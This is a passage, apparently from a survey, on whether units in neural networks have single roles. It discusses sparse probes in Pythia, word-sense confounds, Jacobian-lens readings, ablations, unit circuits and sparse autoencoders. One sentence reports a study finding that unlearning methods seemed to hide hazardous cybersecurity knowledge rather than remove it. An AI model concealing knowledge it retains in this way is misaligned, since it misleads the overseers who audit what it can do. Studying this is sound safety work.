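A further test used several units at once to predict whether a sentence fitted an explanation. The F1 score, which reflects both false positives and false negatives and has a maximum of 1, was 0.73 for 16 units with similar explanations and 0.69 for 16 random units from a layer. Information about these concepts was evidently spread widely across the units, as information about identity was in the face-recognition network.

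Newer methods produce better explanations. Cammarata's 2026 audit of the same model and the simulation test by Tigges and colleagues don't change the result of the 2023 test, but both suggest that many of the failures came from the explanations.

### Starting from the feature

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) instead chose a feature, such as French text, and looked for units that detected it. They used sparse probes, which are simple classifiers that can use only k units of a layer. With k = 1, a probe finds the single unit that best separates inputs with the feature from inputs without it. They searched for more than 100 features in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

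Some of the features were compound terms such as "social security" and "prime factors", which mean something different from their separate words. Many units in early layers seemed to detect one of these terms almost perfectly when the other phrases tested contained only one of its words. On a wider range of text, the same units responded to many unrelated phrases. One responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a collection of 10 billion tokens, 16 of this unit's top 20 examples were German words starting with "Schönhe", so a researcher who read only those 16 would have missed the other phrases that activate it.

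None of these units could identify "social security" alone, but the sum of three units' activations separated it almost perfectly from all the other phrases in the data. This works if all three units respond to that phrase and few other phrases activate all three. For example, if "social security" gives each unit an activation of 1, its total is 3. A phrase that gives one unit an activation of 2 and the others 0 has a total of only 2, even though it activates that one unit more strongly.

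Gurnee and colleagues point out that phrases are well suited to sharing units because only one phrase of a given length can end at any token. A model can therefore represent many two-word phrases without any two occurring at the same position. The first quarter of the layers had unusually large input weights and strongly negative biases, as an idealised model of this kind of sharing predicts.

Recursive generalization might still connect "prime factors" to "International Coven" through a chain of intermediate meanings. To find out, someone would have to follow the unit through training, which Gurnee and colleagues suggest as future work.

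Gurnee and colleagues found a different kind of unit in the middle layers. Some of these units responded to a whole context, such as French text or the programming language Go. One activated for the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Switching off one French unit in the smallest model raised the loss on French text by 8% and had little effect on other text. In the largest model, switching off a single unit raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%. These units seem to have one role, although the researchers stress that a rare second trigger would be extremely difficult to rule out.

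In several of their cases, the label was too narrow. Units that seemed to detect the names of particular kinds of athlete actually responded to anything related to the sport, except for the hockey unit, which apparently responded to Canada. Another unit separated the titles of research papers from other text almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations.

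These two results are compatible because paper titles are rare. Suppose the unit activates on 980 of 1,000 paper-title tokens and on 0.1% of a million other tokens. It makes almost no mistakes in a test with equal numbers of both kinds, but in ordinary text, 1,000 of its 1,980 activations are outside paper titles. The researchers found that the real unit's remaining activations were on section titles, so changing the label from "paper titles" to "titles" accounted for them.

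A sparse probe needs labelled examples of each feature, so it can find only features that someone has thought of. Sparse autoencoders don't need labelled examples and have become a more popular way to search for features. The phrase units are still some of the clearest examples of unrelated triggers in real language models, but they all come from one family of models that predates today's gated units.

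### The same word with different meanings

A unit that activates for both a bank that lends money and the bank of a river seems to have two roles. But it might simply detect the word "bank" before the network has worked out which meaning applies. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested how often this happens by varying word and meaning separately:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
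|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "Bank" as a lender in both sentences | "Bank" as a lender and as a riverside |
| **Different word** | Two synonyms | Two unrelated words |

Researchers used 407 nouns and verbs from a collection in which people had marked the meaning of each word. For each pair of sentences, they compared the activations of a model's MLP units at the two words. They did this for nine models, from BERT with 110 million parameters to LLaMA-2 with 70 billion.

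In all nine, the activations were more similar for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. In the largest model, for example, the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076. To compare models, Ait Hou and Hwa calculated

R = (S_word − S_meaning) / (S_both − S_neither)

where S is the average similarity of pairs that share only the word, only the meaning, both or neither. If sharing a word adds w to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds m, this becomes

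R = (w − m) / (w + m)

An R of zero means that word and meaning contribute equally, and the word's share of the total is (1 + R)/2. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share fell from about 87% to about 65%.

Much of this overlap is present before the first layer, because a word enters the network as the same vector whatever it means. In GPT-2, those starting vectors give R = 0.71. R exceeds this value only in the first layer, so the later layers seem to gradually replace information about the word with information about its meaning.

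For each word, Ait Hou and Hwa then took the difference between a GPT-2 unit's average activations for the two meanings and divided it by the typical variation within each meaning. They called a unit sense-selective if the result was above 2, and sense-blind if it was below 0.5 and the unit was fairly active. Fewer than 1% of the units in any layer were sense-selective.

| Units that the classifier could use | Correct about the meaning | Correct about the word |
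|---|---|---|
| Sense-selective | 91.1% | About 85% |
| Sense-blind | 41.9% | About 85% |
| Random | 68.9% | About 85% |

The gap between the first two rows exists partly because the researchers sorted the units by how well they distinguished the meanings. In a separate check that avoids this problem, the researchers used no information about meaning when they identified units that responded reliably to a particular word. Of these units, 67.3% were sense-blind and only 0.1% were sense-selective.

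The random units did much better than guessing, although hardly any of them can have been sense-selective, so many units must carry a little information about meaning. In another test, on 20 nouns in Wikipedia sentences, the sense-blind units identified the meaning 83.6% of the time, compared with 89.8% for the most selective quarter of units. So units that seem sense-blind individually can distinguish meanings together, unless one meaning of each noun was much more common than the others.

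Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Between 18% and 36% of the autoencoder features active for these words blended two senses, and an autoencoder with four times as many features did no better. But a feature that blends senses does not necessarily detect a word. One such feature responded about equally to both senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it encodes word form, but these words have no form in common. A feature active on almost half of all inputs may fail to distinguish senses because it is not selective about anything.

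Shared words explain only part of the measured polysemanticity. Among inputs containing words with several meanings, about 57% of the cases where two inputs activated a unit flagged as polysemantic by a standard measure involved a shared word but no shared concept. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the measure for word detectors, they reclassified only 6.5% of the flagged units in one middle layer and 10.4% on average across layers. They consider the correction conservative, but a shared word cannot explain a unit that responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

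### Giving a unit several descriptions

The methods so far mostly give each unit one description. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number vary. One language model drafts broad descriptions of the texts that activate a unit most strongly, and another splits these into separate conditions, such as "activates for the symbol #". The program then groups similar conditions. Finally, a language model revises one description per group for up to five rounds, using a simulation score as feedback.

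The researchers studied the 200 most frequently active units in each of four layers of three models. They found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per unit in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Revision raised the average score by about 0.05 to 0.10, for instance from 0.45 to 0.51 in one layer of Llama and from 0.52 to 0.62 in one layer of Gemma.

The versions with and without revision used the same groups, so this improvement does not show that several descriptions are better than one. The researchers compare their method with single descriptions only through a few examples, which can support either side. For one Llama unit, the single description covered the names of particular American towns, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often near a mention of a university. NeuronScope gave three meanings: the word "Rolla", towns known for an institution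 or event, and towns anywhere in the world. Each meaning includes the one before it, so they look more like one role at three levels of breadth than three separate roles.

NeuronScope's count of a unit's meanings can also be too low. For another unit, the first draft mentioned words such as "calculate" and "compute", but all six final descriptions were about symbols and programming code. NeuronScope groups written descriptions instead of the activations themselves, so its count depends on the wording of the first model's draft and on which conditions remain after the grouping.

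### Shared units or broad roles

The phrase units in Pythia's early layers are the best evidence here for shared units. The phrases that activate any one of them have no apparent connection, and the model can distinguish those phrases only by combining several units. A broader label for a unit would be useful only if it also excluded the many phrases that don't activate it.

The title unit is evidence for one broad role, because its second group of inputs fitted a slightly wider label that was still specific enough to test. The word detectors are too, if responding to a word counts as one role whatever the word means. The French and Go units also seem to have a single role, but researchers found them by searching for such units, so they don't show how common single-role units are.

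The remaining figures depend mainly on how strong an activation must be to count and how broad a label may be. The 50% of activating sentences that the 2023 explanations missed could include many weak activations, and the towns in NeuronScope could count as one meaning or three. An estimate for a whole network would have to include early layers as well as late ones, and researchers would have to set both limits before looking at the units.

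## Whether a unit's contribution to the output changes with context

The phrase units in Pythia respond to inputs with nothing in common, but this doesn't show what those units do once they are active. An MLP unit always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, so only the size and sign of its contribution can vary. A unit that responds to many unrelated inputs could therefore still play a single role.

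Later layers also read that vector with fixed weights. Suppose a unit has activation a and output vector v, and a later unit has input weights w. Ignoring normalisation, the first unit adds

a(w · v)

to the later unit's sum. Training fixes both w and v, so the amount added depends only on a. Its effect depends on the rest of the later unit's sum. If a is 4 and w · v is 0.5, the first unit adds 2, which a later ReLU unit can treat in several ways:

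| Rest of the later unit's sum | Later activation without the contribution | Later activation with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The unit's contribution is the same in every row, but it has no effect in the first row and its full effect in the last. So whether a unit does the same thing in every context depends on whether we measure what it adds to the stream or what changes as a result.

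### Early ablation studies

Early studies of image classifiers measured only the final effect. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues switched units off and compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity:

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all the other classes. A unit that averages 4 on one class and 1 on the rest has a selectivity of 0.6. Highly selective units were no more important for accuracy than other units. The researchers also switched off growing numbers of units at once. Networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks that had learned to generalise, so the networks that generalised seemed to depend less on any particular unit.

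Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity during training in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) by adding a term to the loss that either rewarded or penalised it. In a network trained on small photographs in ten classes, they reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy. Reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by only about 2%. In another network, trained on more classes, lower selectivity improved accuracy by more than 2%. Training for higher selectivity reduced accuracy in all the networks they tested.

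These results are good evidence that classifiers don't need units devoted to single classes, but much weaker evidence about whether units have single roles, because a role does not have to match a class. A unit that detects wheels would be active for cars, buses and bicycles, so its class selectivity would be low even though its role is simple to describe. The same is true of the pose units that Cammarata describes in InceptionV1.

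Average accuracy can also hide a large effect on just a few classes, such as the snow unit's effect on "ski resort". If a classifier has 365 equally common classes, losing ten percentage points of accuracy on one of them lowers overall accuracy by less than 0.03 points. Opposite effects can cancel out in an average.

### Reading an output vector as words

To find out what a unit adds, researchers have to translate its output vector into something people can read. The simplest method for language models is the logit lens, which applies the model's last step to a vector from an earlier layer. Hugging Face's *J-Space* gives the formula:

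scores = W_U norm(h)

Here h is the residual stream at that layer, norm is the model's final normalisation, and W_U is the matrix that turns a vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The result shows which token the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. In practice, they add something that depends partly on h.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, makes an allowance for those layers. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes. In this case, it records how much each number in the final layer's vector would change if one slightly changed each number in the earlier vector. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the lens as a way to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. It averages the slopes over many prompts and token positions. If J is the average for a layer,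 the scores become

scores = W_U norm(Jh)

To see which tokens a single unit promotes, one can replace h with the unit's output vector v and look at the tokens with the highest scores. If the unit's activation is negative, it adds a negative multiple of v, which reverses the order of the scores.

Averaging Jacobians gives each vector the same reading in every context. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes an earlier method that averaged Jacobians over examples of a single relation, such as musicians and their instruments. That average recovered "trumpet" from the model's representation of Miles Davis. An average over musicians and their birthplaces would presumably have recovered something else from it. An average over all kinds of text blends these readings.

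Averaging can hide the change in sign of the earlier unit, which adds when c is 1 and subtracts when c is 0. If the two contexts are equally common, the unit's average slope is zero and the lens shows no effect. If c is 1 in 90% of contexts, the average slope is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the lens shows a clear positive effect, which has the wrong sign in the other 10% of contexts.

In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) treated the Jacobian as the best linear approximation of the later layers near a given input, and the lens's reading as an average over the model's expected outputs at later positions. They found most of the measured influence in a small part of the Jacobians. As *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* explains, they then kept only the pairs of token positions with the largest Jacobians. The readings contained fewer irrelevant tokens, and some intermediate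 concepts became visible in earlier layers. The plain average had evidently diluted some of the most important effects.

### How often a unit adds two unrelated things

Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to revisit three objections to studying single units: that single units respond to unrelated inputs, that representations change from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over many units. They tested their conclusions by switching units off or moving the units' outputs to other layers. They did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program and published it on 23 November 2026.

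They found that a unit added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, much less often than the variety of inputs that activate units might suggest. This is possible because a unit can make the same contribution in unrelated contexts, as the unit for "John" does for the password cracker and the Gospel author.

The result also bears on superposition. Suppose that a unit serves two unrelated features, A and B, on the output side as well as the input side. Its output vector then has to combine a part for each:

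v = v_A + v_B

If a unit represents two features, A and B, later layers have to cancel a false signal for B whenever A activates the unit, as in the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained to compute absolute values. In a language model, the J-lens should show words for both features. Shone and Dunlap's result suggests that clear cases of this kind are rare.

The lens is less informative about units that serve many features. If a unit's output vector is the sum of small parts for fifty features, the lens might show no recognisable concept, and an observer couldn't tell that the unit serves more than one feature. To rule out this kind of sharing, one would need to know how many units have output vectors that the lens can't read.

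Some roles may be impossible to read as words. According to Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, the concepts the lens finds are a privileged set on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. A unit that mainly adjusts the model's confidence, or helps an attention head find the right earlier token, could have an important role without promoting any particular word.

The lens can also make two concepts look like one, because in its original form it ranks single tokens, and one token can stand for several things. If one unit adds "the name John" and another adds a mixture of "the password cracker" and "the evangelist", the lens might show "John" for both. Ait Hou and Hwa found that many units respond to a word whatever its meaning, and a unit's output can be ambiguous in the same way.

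A gated unit can have two unrelated roles without adding two concepts at once. Its positive pole could promote one concept and its negative pole another. The two poles are never active on the same token, so counting the concepts added at once would miss the unit's two roles. This problem does not arise for the "John" unit because it uses only one pole.

A low rate can still matter in a large computation. If a circuit has 100 active units and each has an independent 1% chance of adding two unrelated concepts, the expected number of such units is one, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Anyone explaining the circuit would probably have to account for such a unit, even though few of the 100 would be like it.

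### Moving a unit's output to another layer

Shone and Dunlap found that a unit's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If a model represented concepts differently from layer to layer, the same vector could mean one thing in layer 10 and another in layer 20, and researchers would need a separate dictionary for each layer.

The residual stream makes it plausible that a unit's contribution to the output changes with context. If a unit in layer 10 of a 32-layer model adds a vector v to the stream, layers 11 to 32 can all read v unless a later component cancels it. If a researcher removes v and adds it back after layer 20, only layers 21 to 32 can read it. If v still has a similar effect on the output, layers 11 to 20 either contributed little to that effect or used v much as the later layers do.

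Earlier findings that representations change with depth may be compatible with each contribution keeping its meaning. The residual stream is the sum of everything added so far, so its overall pattern can change a great deal even if the meaning of each contribution does not.

This result counts against one form of context dependence, in which different layers respond to the same vector in unrelated ways. It is less relevant to differences between texts, because changing which layers receive an output within one text leaves the surrounding words and most of the other activations in place. A vector could keep its meaning across layers in every text and still have different effects in different texts.

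### Facts spread over many units

Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many units to make a model get a fact wrong, which fits the older view that factual knowledge is spread across many units. But they also found that the units involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. They describe recall as following several interpretable paths.

When several units support the same output, no single one may seem necessary. Suppose the model is completing a sentence about the author of the fourth Gospel, and "John" scores 3 points higher than its nearest rival, "Luke". Eight units each add 0.5 to John's lead, and the rest of the network reduces it by 1 overall. Removing any one of the eight would still leave John ahead by 2.5 points if the other contributions stayed the same.

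| Units switched off | John's lead over Luke | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | John |
| 1 | 2.5 | John |
| 6 | 0 | Tie |
| 7 | −0.5 | Luke |

Switching off one unit at a time and recording only the answer would suggest that none of the eight matters, but measuring the lead would show that each contributes equally. In a real model, later layers might also replace some of the missing contribution, which would make each unit look even less important.

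Units can be easy to interpret even when a fact is spread over them. Shone and Dunlap's account of facts resembles code A in the earlier table of red and blue shapes, where each unit had a simple description. One unit might promote names of apostles, another words from the Gospels, and a third the name "John". No single unit holds the whole fact, but an observer could see why each is involved.

A wrong answer also doesn't prove that a model has lost a fact. In their companion study, Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Similarly, if switching off a group of units makes a model fail a question, the model may still be able to answer if asked differently.

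### Small circuits made of units

If many units each contribute a little to a fact, circuits made of units might be too large to study. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to score "are" above "is" after "The parents", for example, and the reverse after "The parent". Some sentences contained a second noun, as in "The secretaries near the cars". They measured success by m, the difference between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect verb forms.

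They used 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns to select units, and tested the selection on 40 new pairs. To test a circuit, they fixed everything outside it at its average value and measured how much of the original behaviour remained:

Faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m_full is the full model's result, m_circuit the result with only the circuit working normally, and m_none the result with everything held fixed. If these are 4, 3.8 and 0.5, the faithfulness is 3.3/3.5, or 94%. They also ran the opposite test, holding the circuit fixed and leaving the rest of the model alone. If the circuit contains everything relevant, little of the behaviour should remain.

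Earlier studies had compared sparse autoencoders with the output of an MLP layer, which is the sum of what all its units add to the stream. Arora and colleagues used the units' activations instead, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. One reason is that a single active unit adds a vector of 4,096 numbers, most of them usually not zero, so describing its contribution takes thousands of numbers using the layer's output but only one using its activation. Arora and colleagues also point to the preferred axes that the nonlinear function creates, which the layer's output lacks.

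They also estimated each unit's importance with RelP instead of Integrated Gradients, which most earlier work used. Integrated Gradients moves a unit's activation in steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the paired sentence and averages the slope of the result along the way, which can be noisy in deep models. RelP treats the model as linear around one input by fixing the attention weights, the normalisation and the multiplier inside each Swish function at their current values. When a gated unit multiplies two numbers, RelP gives each number half the credit. If the numbers are 2 and 3, the credit adds up to 6 instead of 12.

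With both changes, about 200 units were enough for near-perfect results in both tests, and circuits made of units were as small as those made of sparse autoencoder features. This is fewer than one in 2,000 of the 458,752 MLP units in Llama 3.1 8B. The number of different units may be even smaller, because the method counts the same unit twice if it appears at two token positions.

RelP treats each input's context as fixed, so it could miss some important units. In the earlier example with h = 1 and c = 0.8, fixing the pattern of active units would give h no importance, although switching it off lowers y from 0.6 to 0. Integrated Gradients, starting from h = 0, would give the correct 0.6. But Arora and colleagues tested the selected units in the original model, with all its nonlinear steps intact, and such cases evidently weren't common enough to undermine the circuits for subject–verb agreement.

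The circuits are also evidence that units behave consistently within this task. The researchers averaged each unit's importance over the training sentences, so a unit that helped in half of them and did equal harm in the other half would have scored near zero. The units with high averages accounted for almost all of the behaviour on new sentences, so few important units can have had effects that kept reversing. However, the task covers only four sentence patterns, and the same units might have different effects in a story or a computer program.

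### One contribution with several effects

Arora and colleagues also studied questions that require going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of units for individual steps, such as city to state, and could change the model's answer by steering those units.

Suppose one of these units adds "Texas" to the stream. This helps the model reach "Austin" if the question is about the state's capital, or "Houston" if it is about the state's largest city. The unit's contribution is the same in both cases, but its effect on the final answer depends on the question. Someone who understands both the contribution and the question can predict both effects.

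Some evidence suggests that models reuse intermediate concepts in this way. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* describes experiments in which researchers used the J-lens to swap one concept in the stream for another. The swaps redirected answers to two-step questions and, in separate experiments, changed answers about different attributes of the same thing. If later layers had used each concept for only one kind of answer, a swap should not have worked across several attributes. However, these experiments changed directions in the stream, and each direction may combine the outputs of many units.

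The available measurements capture different parts of this process:

| Measurement | What it reveals about the unit's contribution | What it reveals about the later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the output vector with the J-lens | What it adds, if words can express it | The average effect across contexts |
| Moving the output to another layer | Whether its meaning depends on the layer | Whether the result changes when different layers read it |
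| Switching the unit off on one prompt | Nothing directly | The effect in that context |
| Measuring average damage over a dataset | Nothing directly | The average effect, in which opposites can cancel |
| Tracing which later units use the output | Nothing directly | How its use varies across the inputs tested |

Shone and Dunlap's 1% result mainly concerns contributions. It doesn't directly test the view that context sets a unit's role, because on that view the role can change while the contribution stays the same. The subcircuits that Tigges and colleagues traced are more relevant because they include the later units that use the output. Their finding that most units have one dominant mode suggests that this later use also varies only within limits.

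Steering gives some further evidence. Shone and Dunlap's companion study found that adding the output vectors of selected units could change a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. This would be difficult if a vector's effect reversed unpredictably from one text to the next. But steering can work on average and still fail in particular contexts, as it did when researchers activated an image generator's door units in the sky part of an image.

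Context should also matter less for units near the output, because fewer layers remain to change the effect of what they add. The unit for "John" is in layer 28 of a 32-layer model, so it is a favourable case for finding a consistent effect. A vector from an early layer passes through many more nonlinear steps before it affects the predicted word. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to choose units from every depth, measure their effects in many kinds of text and check how well each unit's average effect predicts its effect in a given text.

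Even this comparison could miss a rare combination like the one in Neel Nanda's example of pointed objects and socks. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda is concerned that a complete picture will be hard to guarantee. An average is especially likely to miss such exceptions. If a unit's output has a slope of 1 in ordinary contexts and −1 in one context out of a million, the average slope is 0.999998.

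## Whether a different set of components restores single roles

A unit may seem to have several roles because the network's features don't line up with single units. If so, describing the same activations along the features' directions should give components with one role each. On the superposition view, a layer has more of these directions than units. If the features only lie at an angle to the units, rotating the axes should be enough, without adding directions. If Cammarata is right that most units already have one main role, other directions should be little or no easier to interpret. Telling these views apart therefore depends on both how many directions are needed and how easy they are to interpret.

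### Principal components

The simplest alternative to units is the set of principal components, the perpendicular axes that Parde and colleagues used on the face-recognition network. In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared these components with single units in the image classifier AlexNet. For each component or unit, they made a sequence of images running from one end of its range to the other. The 22 participants saw this sequence and a shuffled copy, and had to pick the one that changed coherently. In every layer, participants did better on average with components than with units.

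Accounting for 80% of the variance in one layer took 42 components, compared with 2,782 units. Components were certain to need the smaller number, because the method chooses them for their variance. Removing the highest-variance components usually reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of units, but it also removed more of the layer's activity. The user study is therefore better evidence that components are easier to interpret.

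Even so, components may not match human concepts better than single units do. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) also examined AlexNet and found that single units matched most concepts better than linear combinations of units did. Both results can be true, because a sequence of images can change smoothly, say from fine to coarse texture, without any part of it matching a concept on a list.

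Principal components can't separate more features than a layer has dimensions, because they must all be perpendicular. In the pentagon from the toy model, five features share two dimensions, so there are only two components and each must mix several features. If the five features are independent and equally common, the activations vary equally in every direction, so the choice of axes is arbitrary.

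Components can miss a feature even when there are enough dimensions. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), Dey, Taylor and colleagues built 28 artificial edge detectors that differed in frequency, angle and phase. Principal component analysis found frequency and phase but missed angle. A related method that doesn't require perpendicular directions found all three.

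### Learned directions that need not be perpendicular

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested less restricted directions in three experiments, recruiting 481 participants. They chose 80 units in each of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. For each unit, they took the 300 images that activated it most and expressed the layer's activations on those images as sums of ten directions, using no negative numbers. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

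Participants saw nine images that strongly activated the unit or direction and nine that did not. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine, so guessing would be right half the time. In the first experiment, people could sometimes succeed just by noticing that one of the new images showed the wrong kind of animal. The other two experiments reduced this problem by matching the kinds of object in both sets.

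| Experiment | Correct for units | Correct for learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, objects matched | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, objects matched | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The learned directions were consistently easier to recognise, although the units also scored well above 50%. The procedure gave the directions an advantage, since the researchers fitted them to the images and kept the most common of ten. Ten directions are far fewer than the units in these layers, so the result doesn't show that the layers had more features than units.

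*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) found a similar result, using a clustering method to find 128 directions in the activity of 128 units. The directions scored higher than the units on a measure based on image similarity, even when the units already scored well. Directions can therefore be cleaner than units without outnumbering them, which is what one would expect if some features lie at an angle to the units' axes.

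### How a sparse autoencoder works

To find more directions than a layer has units, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder, which has one hidden layer and learns from the activations of the network under study. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this form:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here x is the list of activations from the layer. The first line is the encoder, which turns x into a longer list, f, with one number for each autoencoder feature. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each number in f by a fixed direction, which is a column of W_d, and adds the results to get a reconstruction, x̂. Training adjusts both parts to reduce

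L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises activity in the hidden layer, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with few features. All the directions have a length of one, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the numbers in f smaller and the directions longer.

The earlier example of a layer with three inputs and two units shows why the penalty matters. When one input is active at a time, the layer's activations are (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). An autoencoder with only the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can reconstruct all three patterns, but it needs both features for (1, 1), and their strengths add up to 2. If it also has the direction (0.707, 0.707), it can reconstruct (1, 1) with that feature alone, at a strength of 1.414. The penalty favours this second option, which gives each of the three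 inputs its own feature.

The penalty also makes every feature come out slightly too weak. If a feature's true strength is a, the value of f that minimises (a − f)² + λf is a − λ/2, so features weaker than λ/2 disappear. Some later autoencoders have no penalty and instead keep only the k largest features on each input.

### The first large sets of features

Bricken and colleagues first tried to build language models without superposition, including some in which only one unit could be active at a time, but the units were still polysemantic. They explain this with a model of one on-off unit and four equally common features, each predicting a different next word. If the unit is active for only one feature, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it is active for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Mixing two features therefore improves the predictions even though no two directions overlap.

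They then trained autoencoders on the 512 MLP units of a one-layer language model, using 8 billion examples of their activations. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 features, and the researchers mainly studied one with 4,096. One researcher rated a sample of 162 features and units without knowing which were which, using examples from across the range of activations, not just the strongest. The median score was 0 for units, meaning he couldn't form a hypothesis, and 12 for features. Anything above 8 was quite interpretable.

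In another test, a language model used a description of each feature or unit to predict which next words it made more likely. The predictions were right 74% of the time for features and 58% for units, compared with 50% for guessing.

One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. No single unit matched this feature, and the unit with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of languages other than English. When Bricken and colleagues trained a second language model from a different random start, an autoencoder found a feature in it whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the Arabic feature.

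This is good evidence that clean directions existed in a layer whose units were very hard to read. But only one person rated the sample, and a shortage of units should be most severe in a model with just 512 MLP units. The result is hard to compare with Cammarata's audits, which covered much larger models and put more weight on strong activations.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In all three, an average of fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. They found features for many things, including the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science and transport infrastructure. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were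 never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

These autoencoders read the residual stream, which has no preferred axes, so finding clean directions there says little about whether MLP units are mixed.

### Clean features without superposition

Clean features that outnumber the units seem to be just what the superposition view predicts. But an autoencoder can also find them in a layer that has no superposition. In the earlier example of red and blue shapes, one unit was active for red objects and the other for circles. The two units have the same patterns of activity as the layer with three inputs:

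| Activations | Meaning if three features share two units | Meaning if colour and shape have one unit each |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | x₁ | Red square |
| 0, 1 | x₂ | Blue circle |
| 1, 1 | x₃ | Red circle |

An autoencoder receives only the activations, so it would learn the same three directions in both cases. There would be more directions than units, and each direction would have a simple description. But in the last column each unit already had one role, and the autoencoder would have replaced "red" and "circle" with combinations of the two.

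This possibility weakens the inference from clean features to superposition. The inference would be stronger if researchers could show that each direction plays a single role in the network's own computation.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

The features might also reflect the text rather than anything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with versions that had random weights. In some of these versions, the initial token vectors were random too. As a control, they gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, so the model couldn't recognise repeated tokens.

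For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 features, then used the descriptions to judge whether marked tokens in a text were the ones that activated a feature. The scores for trained and random models were often similar, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random models was larger for small models than for large ones. Other common measures, such as how well the autoencoder reconstructed the activations, were also often similar.

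Random weights can preserve much of the structure in the input. If an input is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not the sparse coefficients z, so an autoencoder may still be able to recover them. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random networks can make their input look sparser than it was. They don't know which effect explains the results for language models.

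Another measurement did separate the trained models from the random ones. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of zero, while one equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of three bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models. It was generally lower in the random models and didn't rise in the same way, so most of their features probably detected only one or a few tokens.

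Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar when they shuffled their model's weights. The autoencoder found many features for single tokens, such as "file" and "nature", but the team couldn't interpret most of the others.

Heap and colleagues' result shows that a high average score for descriptions is weak evidence of learned features, because features for single tokens are easy to describe and exist without any learning. It also removes one argument that training produces superposition, since an untrained network can yield a large set of clean directions. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models.

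### Features that change with the autoencoder

Bricken and colleagues found that larger autoencoders divided some of the features found by smaller ones into several. If a layer had one correct set of features, the larger autoencoders should have found the same features as the smaller ones, plus any the smaller ones missed. Their autoencoder with 512 features had one for Base64 text, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. One of the larger autoencoders had more than a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Some features also merged as the autoencoders grew.

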